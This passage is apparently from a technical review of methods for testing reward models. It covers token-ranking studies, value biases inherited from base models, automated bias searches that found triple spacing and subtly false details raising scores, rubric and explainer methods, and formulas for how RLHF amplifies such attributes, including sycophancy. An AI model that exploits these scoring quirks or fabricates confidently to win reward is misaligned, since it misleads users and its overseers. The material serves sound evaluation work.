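They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average between two reward models was 0.55, so they agreed on about 78% of pairs. The average between models and people was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320. The site's users are volunteers, not a representative sample, so the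 disagreement between models is a firmer result than the disagreement between models and people. A developer therefore can't swap one highly ranked reward model for another and expect the same preferences.

### Asking for the worst thing

Asking for the worst thing reverses the ranking only in part, though the reversal should be nearly complete. Nine of the ten models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones on the "best" question, but only five showed the opposite pattern on the "worst" question.

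Many tokens, including much of the code, score badly on both questions. A few score well on both, such as "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The sum of a token's two scores shows how highly the model scores it regardless of the question, and the difference shows how much its score depends on the question. A single positive question can't separate these two effects.

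Common words also tend to score higher. Christian and colleagues found a significant effect of word frequency in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Because positive words are more common in English, they then controlled for each word's sentiment, and the effect was significant in two, five and eight models respectively. The evidence that reward models overrate common words is therefore fairly strong for "worst", but most of the apparent effect for "best" may come from sentiment. They suspect the bias comes from the underlying language model, which learned to predict common words.

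### Low scores for the names of identity groups

GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, and "blacks" was among the lowest for GRM-Gemma2-2B. These scores are hard to interpret on their own because the name of any group of people is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A low score could mean only that the answer doesn't fit the question.

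EloEverything's human users ranked "Black people" at about 200, while the reward models ranked it at 6,591 on average. In a separate search for short answers, "Jews" also appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. The word itself seems to lower the score, since a model that rated the group as bad would score it high on the "worst" question.

Christian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that names of minority groups appear in the training data mostly in rejected, unsafe responses, so the model learns to penalise them. The penalty may not carry over to ordinary text. In Kumar and colleagues' prefix test, a different reward model scored responses that began "I am black." above otherwise identical ones that began "I am white." To find out whether a model disfavours a particular group, a tester would need to score the names of majority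 groups too, and use full sentences. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used opinions on controversial topics instead and found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

### From rankings to agency and communion

Comparing the top words in two rankings, "freedom" and "love", suggests a difference in values but leaves much to the reader's interpretation. The 2026 follow-up instead used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One pair of lists covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, relationships with others ("family", "friendship").

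The researchers scored 263 of these words instead of the whole vocabulary. They used 27 positive and 27 negative versions of the question, made by combining three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for one word. This required about 14,000 scores per model. For each model and question, they took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

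On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative questions, both differences reversed. This rules out a general bias toward certain words, which would shift the ranks in the same direction on both kinds of question.

The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43. For two bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.4 means a random draw from the higher one is larger than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The distributions for the model families therefore overlap a good deal.

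A second set of lists, for five moral concepts, gave less consistent results. On positive questions, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference had the same direction on both kinds of question, so those results may reflect how the models score the words themselves, whatever the question.

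Comparing ten public models can't establish that the base model causes the difference. In the first study, the base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely the models' rankings agreed, but most of that disappeared once the regression included RewardBench rank. Three of the four Gemma-based models were also the three highest-ranked of the ten on RewardBench, so the effect of the base model is hard to separate from that of RewardBench rank.

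### How much preference data reduces the difference

To isolate the effect of the base model, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the full token search on each copy using the "greatest thing" question.

When the Gemma-based and Llama-based models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the difference between them in agency and communion was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families".

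They repeated the training with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data had little effect, but more data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. But a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one after 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

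These runs are much better evidence of inheritance than the ten public models, because only the base model varied. But they cover only small models and one question. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference with the same data.

### Which parts need more than scores

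| Part of the two studies | What a tester needs |
|---|---|
| Scoring a word list | A score for each answer |
| Scoring the whole vocabulary | The same, and the list of tokens |
| Searching for longer answers | Gradients, and so the weights |
| Tracing the difference to base models | Log-probabilities from the base models |
| Following the difference through training | Copies saved during training |

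An outside tester who doesn't know the vocabulary can use any list of words, including one chosen for the product being tested. Such a list will miss unexpected words like "sonder".

Searching every sequence of several tokens would take too many queries, so Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm designed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. They ran it only on GRM-Gemma2-2B.

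One of its results is easy to check without gradients. On the original question, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, but "LOVE" in Markdown bold, with two asterisks on each side, scored 9.05. The asterisks added about 4.5 points, while the gap between "LOVE" and "wonder" was less than 0.5. The best one-token answer can score far below the best short answer, so a tester with access only to scores should try a few formatted versions of the top words.

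Tracing the difference to the base models didn't involve a reward model at all. The researchers compared how likely Llama and Gemma were to write each word, and found the same lean towards agency and communion, both in the chat versions and in the versions with only pretraining. To compare two models across all their shared tokens, they used

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a token. The weight ½(p + q) is there because the log-ratio alone favours tokens that neither model would write. A token with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹ has a log-ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero. A token with p = 0.05 and q = 0.60 has a log-ratio of only 2.5 and a weighted score of 0.81. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models of different sizes.

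### Whether one-word scores carry over to a policy

Policies rarely answer in one word, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their findings interact with the rest of training. The 54 questions in the follow-up are all rewordings of the same two, so they show that the result holds across different wordings but not whether it holds for advice about a career or a divorce. The longer answers from the gradient search resemble the one-word results, but they come from one reward model and many are ungrammatical.

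Small differences in score can matter for the one-word question itself. Under the best policy in penalised training, a gap in score multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.11 between "freedom" and "LOVE" would triple the odds of "freedom" over "LOVE". Nobody has measured the corresponding gap between two full paragraphs.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* claims that the difference reaches downstream behaviour. Its evidence is the number of communion and agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also favoured communion, but less strongly, averaging 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. This shows that the difference extends to the answers that training would favour most, but the researchers trained no policy, so they did not observe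 downstream behaviour directly.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a policy's base model seemed to affect how it weighed honesty against kindness more than the feedback dataset or training method did. The researchers trained eight policies, one for each combination of two base models, two datasets and two training methods, and tested them with multiple-choice questions, such as what to say about a friend's bad cake. The results show that policies keep traces of their own base models. They don't show whether policies also pick up traces of a reward model's base model, because all the policies trained with an explicit reward model used the same one, ArmoRM.

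In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied free-form answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, largely set the models' stances. Training with PPO on a standard preference dataset then raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems to understate the climate change result. They attribute the weak effect to preference pairs whose two responses express nearly the same values. When they built pairs with clearly contrasting values, preference training did change the models' stances.

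A reward model's lean towards agency probably works in a similar way and has little effect unless the policy writes some responses that stress independence and others that stress relationships. A tester can check for the lean in full-length text by having a rewriter produce one version of the same advice with each emphasis, then comparing their scores. To show that the lean carries over to a policy, a tester would have to train the same policy twice, once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one, and compare the answers. The follow-up's published reward models would make that possible.

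## Searching for biases that nobody has named

A paired test measures an attribute that the tester has already thought of. Exhaustive token search doesn't require the tester to choose an attribute first, but it covers only one-word answers. Four methods from 2026 look for unsuspected preferences in full-length responses, and all of them use language models to express candidate preferences in words or code.

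### From scored samples to tested candidates

Wang and colleagues built their paired test into an automatic search that needs only the reward model's inputs and outputs. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as requests for a workplace email or for agreement with a conspiracy theory. One language model brainstormed situations within each topic and another wrote prompts for each situation. The search runs on one topic at a time, because a preference may exist for only one kind of prompt, as with lists in how-to guides. For each topic, the steps are:

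1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the differences. Another call groups similar proposals, which leaves 64 attributes.
3. GPT-5-mini adds each attribute to existing answers on a small batch of prompts. The reward model's scores give the bias strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reference judge, gives the win rate.
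4. The search keeps the 16 attributes with the best trade-off between a high bias strength and a low win rate.
5. A language model sees how each survivor and its ancestors did, and writes four variations of it. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the fifth round of testing, which keeps 10 attributes.
6. The final attributes face held-out prompts and three different rewriters.

In step 2, the researchers reverse the scores before showing them to the language model. Answers that the reward model scored highly then appear to be bad, which steers the language model towards their flaws. The instructions also don't mention reward models, since that might lead the language model to repeat biases it had read about.

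The trade-off in step 4 uses the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. Suppose four attributes have these results:

| Attribute | Bias strength | Judge's win rate | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1.2 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Q | +0.6 | 0.10 | Yes |
| R | +0.5 | 0.30 | No, because Q beats it on both |
| S | −0.7 | 0.00 | Yes |

The search first drops up to 40% of the candidates for low bias strength and up to 30% for high win rates. It then takes the whole frontier of the rest, then the frontier of what remains, and so on until it has enough candidates. An attribute like S can therefore survive even though the reward model scores responses lower for having it.

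The search proposes up to 320 attributes per topic over five rounds, so some would pass by luck if step 6 did not use new prompts. Wang and colleagues also multiply each p-value by the number of attributes that reach this step. Usually, between zero and five attributes per topic survive. They then remove duplicates, keep only the attributes they think people would find undesirable, and measure those on another set of unseen prompts.

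### How the search reached triple spaces

The strangest result came from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model under test, scores an answer higher if it has three spaces between words instead of one. Wang and colleagues give the ancestry of this attribute:

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
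| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The discovery began by chance, when one of the sampled answers contained a typo and the language model proposed typos as an attribute. The reward model penalized both typos and repeated words, so a search that kept only high bias strengths would probably have dropped them. They could survive because the judge penalized them even more. No candidate can have a win rate below zero, so repeated words had a place near the frontier, and the reward model gave higher scores to one of their variations.

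The figures in the table come from small batches, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. On the unseen test prompts, triple spaces raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, and the judge's win rate was 0.02.

The researchers then measured triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 measurements each. Here are seven of the results:

| Topic | Bias strength of triple spaces |
|---|---|
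| Agreement with a conspiracy theory | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
| The model's own consciousness | +2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| School maths problems | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

Triple spaces clearly raise the reward model's score on 11 topics and clearly lower it on 7. The 20 values average +0.07, so a tester who pooled the topics would have found no bias, even if they had thought to test triple spaces.

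### What else the search found

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Of these, 10 were significant on the test set for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges in the table cover the three rewriters.

| Attribute | Topic | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
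| Explains technical terms in brackets | Model's consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Claims to learn continuously from interactions | Model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Opens by claiming to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Has triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 |
| Praises the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.24 to +1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
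| Suggests a mental-health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Encourages the user to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Describes mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

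To require agreement between at least two rewriters, Wang and colleagues took the second-smallest of the three p-values and doubled it. They did this separately for the reward model and for the judge, so an attribute could pass even if only one rewriter's rewrites showed both effects. The reward model favoured gathering evidence in the rewrites by GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, while the judge disfavoured it in those by GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-5-mini's rewrites showed both effects. The same is true of describing the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. The other eight attributes showed both effects with at least two rewriters.

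GPT-5-mini also did all the rewriting during the search, so the search could select attributes that score well in GPT-5-mini's wording. On the test set, its rewrites had the highest bias strength of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 candidates. That may be because it makes stronger edits, but a search that rotated its rewriters would avoid favoring one model's wording.

Because the uncited quotations suggested a broader fault, the researchers wrote a new attribute by hand, telling the rewriter to add specific but subtly false details about the made-up event. These details raised the score by 2.52 on average (± 0.51), while the judge's win rate was only 0.156. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 2.52 higher has a 93% chance of being preferred. Wang and colleagues speculate that such a preference helps explain why training on human feedback can make language models more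 convincing without making them more accurate. As this example shows, the search may return a special case of the real fault, so a tester should read the pairs and try more general descriptions.

Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 with every rewriter. The judge favored neither version, with a win rate of 0.50, so this candidate didn't meet the definition of a bias and was rejected. But a policy could still learn to end every answer this way.

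### Which of the findings are faults

Advice to see a mental-health professional had the largest bias strength of the ten, but it is also the hardest to call a fault. In one published prompt, a user believes that aircraft trails are a cover for population control, and their family disagrees. The original answer is "I can't help with that." The rewrite adds that the user could consider speaking with a professional if this is causing distress. Some people would find that considerate, but the same advice seems condescending when given to a user who thinks the rapper Tupac is alive in Cuba. Whether the advice is valuable depends on the user, which an average over prompts does not show.

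Wang and colleagues argue that readers can see from their examples that the rewrites are worse, but they collected no human labels. The judge may also have scored a rewrite lower because the edit was clumsy. In the pairs for explaining technical terms, the rewriter put "(software algorithm)" after "computer program" and added three bracketed notes to an answer for a user who had asked for a short one. The judge might have preferred the rewrites if the explanations had been well placed. Likewise, a checklist for reporting misconduct is useless to someone who wants to cheat in an exam but could help someone who has witnessed cheating.

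Short refusals could also explain several of the results. The researchers published three random pairs for each of five attributes. For uncited quotations, mental-health advice and mistakes that get people caught, eight of the nine original answers are brief refusals or statements that the model can't verify something. Adding the mental-health sentence lengthens a 5-word refusal to 18 words. If the reward model gives bare refusals low scores, almost any extra sentence would raise the score. A tester could check this by adding an irrelevant but harmless sentence of the same length and comparing the increases. This problem is less likely to affect the test of invented details, because the rewriter was told to keep refusals as refusals and to keep the length similar.

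### Whether repeated rounds help, and what the search misses

To find out whether several rounds beat one large batch of guesses, Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each with 320 attributes. One ran five rounds with four variations per survivor, another ran three rounds with eight, and the last tested all 320 at once. They scored each version with

score = sum over attributes of R(A_i) × (1 − highest similarity to any stronger attribute)

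where R(A_i) is the bias strength and the similarity compares the written descriptions. For example, take three attributes with strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. If the second is 0.9 similar to the first, and the third is at most 0.2 similar to either, the total is 2.0 + 0.15 + 0.8 = 2.95. A search therefore gains little from finding the same bias twice.

Five rounds did best, followed by three and then one. The researchers ran each version only once, and only six of the 20 topics yielded attributes that passed the final tests. They say firm conclusions would need more runs. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers. The first step can only describe what is in those answers, so this is further evidence that writing variations extends the search.

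A separate experiment tested whether the first step can detect a known bias. The researchers used the same ordinary reward model as both the reward model and the judge. If an answer had a chosen attribute, they added a constant to its score in one role and subtracted the same constant in the other. The three attributes were section headings, lists and openings such as "Sure". They also added random noise to the scores to represent everything else that affects them.

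The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it suggests that the model partly lists the features it sees, whether or not they go with high scores, and that the later tests do the filtering. It did best when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it.

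Each condition had only ten trials. Eight successes out of ten would give a 95% interval from 49% to 94%, so the measured rates are imprecise. The planted attributes were also obvious, and the experiment did not cover the later rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That conclusion seems fair for visible formatting, but nobody has measured how often the full search finds a subtle fault. They also tested only the Skywork-V2 family.

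### Writing a rubric that imitates the reward model

The search returns separate attributes, but a reward model also has to trade them off against each other. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method developed at OpenAI that tries to capture the whole pattern of preferences in one document. Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO) trains a language model to write a rubric, a set of grading criteria in plain language. A separate language model, the judge, reads the rubric and compares two responses. The aim is for the judge to prefer what the reward model prefers:

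minimise over rubrics: average of KL(p ‖ q)

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the reward model's probability that the first response is better, and q is the judge's probability when it follows the rubric. Suppose p is 0.80. The loss is 0.026 if the rubric leads the judge to 0.70, and 0.335 if it leads the judge to 0.40. When p is close to even, at 0.52, a judge at 0.48 picks the other response, but the loss is only 0.003. The objective thus puts most weight on pairs where the reward model has a clear preference.

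In each round of training, the rubric writer produces candidate rubrics, the judge applies each one to a set of pairs, and a reinforcement learning update makes rubrics with better agreement more likely. The system then reviews the earlier attempts and rewrites the writer's instructions. A tester needs only the reward model's scores, since the Bradley-Terry formula turns them into p.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models trained on chat preferences from different groups of people.

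| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | People similar to ordinary ChatGPT users | Experts who know OpenAI's policies better |
| Rubric favours | Lists, code and plans; accepting the user's premise; a confident tone | The exact answer requested; accuracy; refusals under 60 words |
| Rubric penalises | Caution and refusal to guess | Menus of options; invented details; false claims of having done something |

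In the rubric for population A, concrete output is "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The researchers warn that training on such preferences could teach a policy to make things up confidently, and could amplify flattery of the kind seen in GPT-4o. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so we can't tell from the rubrics how much of the contrast comes from the raters. To isolate the raters' effect, a tester would have both reward models score the same pairs.

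A third reward model was trained on human comparisons of how web pages look. Its rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page works. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout even though its buttons were broken. The raters had judged appearance, so the reward model may have learned their preferences correctly. The rubric is still useful because a developer can see from it that the buttons need a separate check.

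For population A, the judge with the learned rubric agreed with the reward model on about 76% of held-out pairs, which is about halfway between guessing (50%) and full agreement. The remaining quarter may be near-ties, which would matter little, or pairs that the reward model scores far apart for reasons missing from the rubric. A tester can find out by sorting the disagreements by the gap between the reward model's two scores and reading those with the largest gaps.

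Rubrics trained directly on the raters' choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. But they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If the 64% uses that definition too, a rubric trained on the reward model's own preferences would have an advantage anyway.

High agreement for a whole rubric does not validate each line, because some lines may have no effect and the judge's own preferences also influence its scores. The early rubrics for population B had elaborate rules, such as a cap on the total score for an invented citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules, and agreement improved. The researchers describe the early rules as easy to misapply, so the final wording partly reflects what the judge can follow. A tester could delete one line at a time and measure how much the agreement falls, and could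 also measure the same judge's agreement with no rubric.

ARGO learns a single rubric for each domain, which can be too coarse if legal documents and sales reports need different criteria. It is also unlikely to reveal a rare quirk. If no training pair contains triple spaces, a rubric line about them can't improve the agreement, so the writer isn't trained to include it.

### Explaining one choice at a time

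*RewardExplainer* explains a reward model's preferences one pair of responses at a time. A small language model, the explainer, receives a prompt, two responses and the reward model's preference between them, and writes short reasons for that preference. It first learns from about 4,800 examples written by GPT-4o, then proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 new pairs. To test each reason, a rewriter adds the stated feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes the feature from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer reasons that pass both tests.

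The two-way test gives some protection against the rewriter's habits. Suppose that rewriting alone shifts any score by c and that the feature adds e. Adding the feature then changes the score by c + e, and removing it changes the score by c − e. The first change is positive and the second negative only if e is larger than the absolute value of c, so a feature can't pass just because the rewriter's style raises the score.

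The researchers tested three reward models and three explainers on 300 new pairs. Between 38 and 48% of the explainers' reasons passed both ways, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o without training and 19 to 23% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. About 25% would pass if the direction of each change were a coin toss. The training helps, but more than half of the explainers' reasons still fail. The test counts only the direction of a change, so a rise of 0.01 counts the same as a rise of 3.

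A feature can also pass the test because the rewrite changed something else. In one example, the user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response says confusingly that they have wings but can't fly naturally. The stated feature is answering directly before giving context. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The score could have risen because the response became more direct or because it now states the correct answer plainly.

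Another example shows a clearer fault. The prompt is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is v = −1. One response gives worked steps and a final answer of 24, while the other gives only the answer 4. Both are wrong, but RM-Mistral-7B, one of the three reward models, scored the worked solution at 4.81 and the bare answer at 2.39. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing the steps from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.59.

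A judge that saw only the explainer's reason could identify the higher-scoring response 82 to 92% of the time. This isn't directly comparable to ARGO's 76%, because the explainer is told which response won before it writes the reason, whereas ARGO's rubric has to predict choices on pairs that its writer has never seen.

To move from single pairs to general biases, the researchers took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a reason only if it passed both ways and the reward model had disagreed with a human label, so this step needs human judgments. GPT-5.5 then merged the remaining reasons into six candidates:

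- padding the answer with more words
- using polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's context
- adding neighbouring topics
- sounding decisive
- attaching precise uncertainty figures

If the reward model agreed with people on three-quarters of the pairs, these six candidates would rest on about a dozen pairs.

A separate summary of 100 pairs lists 15 general preferences, some of which conflict. One is for direct answers with little extra commentary, while another is for answers that add background and broader implications. Both can be true of different pairs, but the list can't be used to predict which will apply to a new pair.

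The researchers also retrained the reward models on existing preference pairs, adding each discovered bias to the worse response so that the models would learn to ignore it. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered biases account for only about 2.5 points of the gain. The advantage over ordinary data was 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for a small Skywork model. These results modestly support the claim that the discovered biases are real for the first two models.

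### Finding shortcuts in the preference data

A bias can come from the preference data, and a tester who has the data can look there before querying any reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by hand when they counted how often annotators chose the response with a list. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads small batches of examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns, such as a response having more than 300 words, and writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. Another language model checks that the code matches its description.

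The program then runs every pattern on all the examples and tests whether the pattern is associated with a particular label. It corrects for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and repeats the test on held-out examples. The odds of the label must also be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it (the odds ratio).

The researchers designed the method for text classifiers but also applied these stages to RewardBench 2. In the Focus domain, 82% of responses longer than 300 words were wrong (odds ratio 6.39), which implies that about 42% of the shorter responses were wrong. A reward model could therefore gain points in this domain by penalising length, without checking whether a response answers the prompt. In maths, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with right answers (odds ratio 22.7). None of the 95 patterns proposed for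 precise instruction following was significant.

No reward model was used to produce these results, although Ravuru and Srivastava write that they recover known biases of reward models. The length result is also the opposite of the usual complaint that reward models favour long responses. Some of the patterns are not shortcuts. In the safety domain, refusing a request about personal information predicted the right response every time, probably because refusing was right. In the Ties domain, names of Hogwarts houses predicted right answers, presumably because one of the questions asks for them.

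Their own experiments with classifiers show why a pattern found in the data still has to be tested on the model. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second were much more likely to be contradictions, with an odds ratio of about 10. The researchers removed such words while keeping the relationship between the sentences, and found no significant effect on either of two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. That test had only 27 usable pairs, so it could have missed a small effect. Three other patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same data. Two reward models trained on the same dataset may likewise learn different shortcuts.

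A tester without the training data can adapt the method by replacing the human labels with the reward model's own choices. The patterns would then describe the reward model's preferences. They would still be correlations, and overlapping attributes would be a problem, as in any comparison of ordinary responses.

### Choosing between the four methods

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | What it is likely to miss |
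|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Wang and colleagues | Prompts on one topic, scores and a reference judge | Attributes with bias strengths and win rates | Faults that the judge shares; features unrelated to anything in the samples |
| ARGO | Pairs of responses with scores | One rubric for the whole domain | Rare quirks; preferences that vary by topic |
| *RewardExplainer* | Pairs with scores, and human labels for finding biases | Reasons for each choice | Features on which the two responses don't differ |
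| UNMASK | Labelled pairs, with no reward model | Patterns as code | Anything that simple code can't detect, such as flattery; biases with another source than the data |

Triple spaces appeared in none of the sampled answers for their topic, so a method that only compares existing responses could not have found them. The evolutionary search found them because it writes new text and scores it. However, its list of separate attributes doesn't show trade-offs like the one in ARGO's rubric for population A, where the reward model accepts small inaccuracies in exchange for concrete output.

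The tester's access further narrows the choice of method. A tester who sees only which of two responses the reward model chooses can run the search with win rates instead of bias strengths, and can train ARGO on those choices instead of probabilities. The two-way test in *RewardExplainer* also works with choices if the tester asks the reward model to compare each response with its edited version. UNMASK is the natural starting point for a developer who has the preference data but hasn't trained the reward model yet.

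Whichever method suggests an attribute, that attribute should then go through the full paired test on new prompts. If it came from ARGO or UNMASK, the test provides the first evidence that the attribute itself changes the score. If it came from the evolutionary search, human labels would show whether people agree with the judge that the attribute is undesirable.

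## Finding out what optimisation against the scores would produce

The tests so far measure how a reward model scores text that a tester collected or wrote. In use, the text comes from a policy, and training or selection favours whatever scores high. The effect of a bias on the policy's answers depends heavily on how often the policy already writes responses with the attribute the bias favours. A bias that looks trivial in a paired test can therefore come to dominate the answers, while a much larger one may never appear in them.

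### How training multiplies an existing habit

Under the penalised training objective, the best policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting. Suppose that an attribute adds δ to the score of any response that has it, whatever else the response contains. Training to the optimum then changes the odds of the attribute, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor:

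new odds = old odds × exp(δ/β)

An attribute that appears in 10% of the starting policy's responses has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. If it adds 0.4 to the score, optimisation with β = 0.1 multiplies those odds by e⁴, or about 55. The odds rise to 6.1, and the attribute ends up in 86% of responses. With β = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by only 2.2, and the attribute ends up in 20%. The table gives a few other cases.

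| Starting rate | δ | Final rate, β = 0.5 | Final rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 20% | 86% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.7% | 96% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.0 | Almost 0% | 0.002% |

The last row resembles the triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found, which raised the score on political questions but appeared in none of the sampled answers. Training can't amplify triple spaces if the policy practically never writes them, but an attribute with a bias less than half as large can spread to most of the policy's answers if a tenth of them already show it.

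These figures assume that δ is the same for every response and that the policy shows the attribute equally often on every prompt. They also assume that δ and β are on the same scale, so a developer who rescales the scores before training has to rescale δ too. The most important assumption is that training reaches the optimum, which real runs often don't. *Alignment Tampering* used a β of 0.001 for its PPO runs. At that setting, an advantage of 0.1 would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰, enough to make almost any attribute the policy already showed appear in nearly every response. Yet when the researchers trained two ordinary models against reward models built from biased preference data, the share of responses containing the keyword "AI" rose only from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These shares were measured at the checkpoint with the highest win rate. The formula is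 therefore better for identifying which attributes are likely to become more common than for forecasting how common they will become.

### When the average gap points the wrong way

Few attributes add the same amount to every response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact change without that assumption. (They write the penalty weight as 1/β, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation. The formulas here keep β as the penalty weight.)

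new rate − old rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here p is the old rate, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses with the attribute, and m₀ is the same average over those without it. The attribute becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues note that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the policy nearly always or nearly never shows the attribute, which effectively removes the amplification. This holds only while the score advantage is modest relative to β. In the fourth row of the table, the attribute starts at 1 in 1,000 and still reaches 96%.

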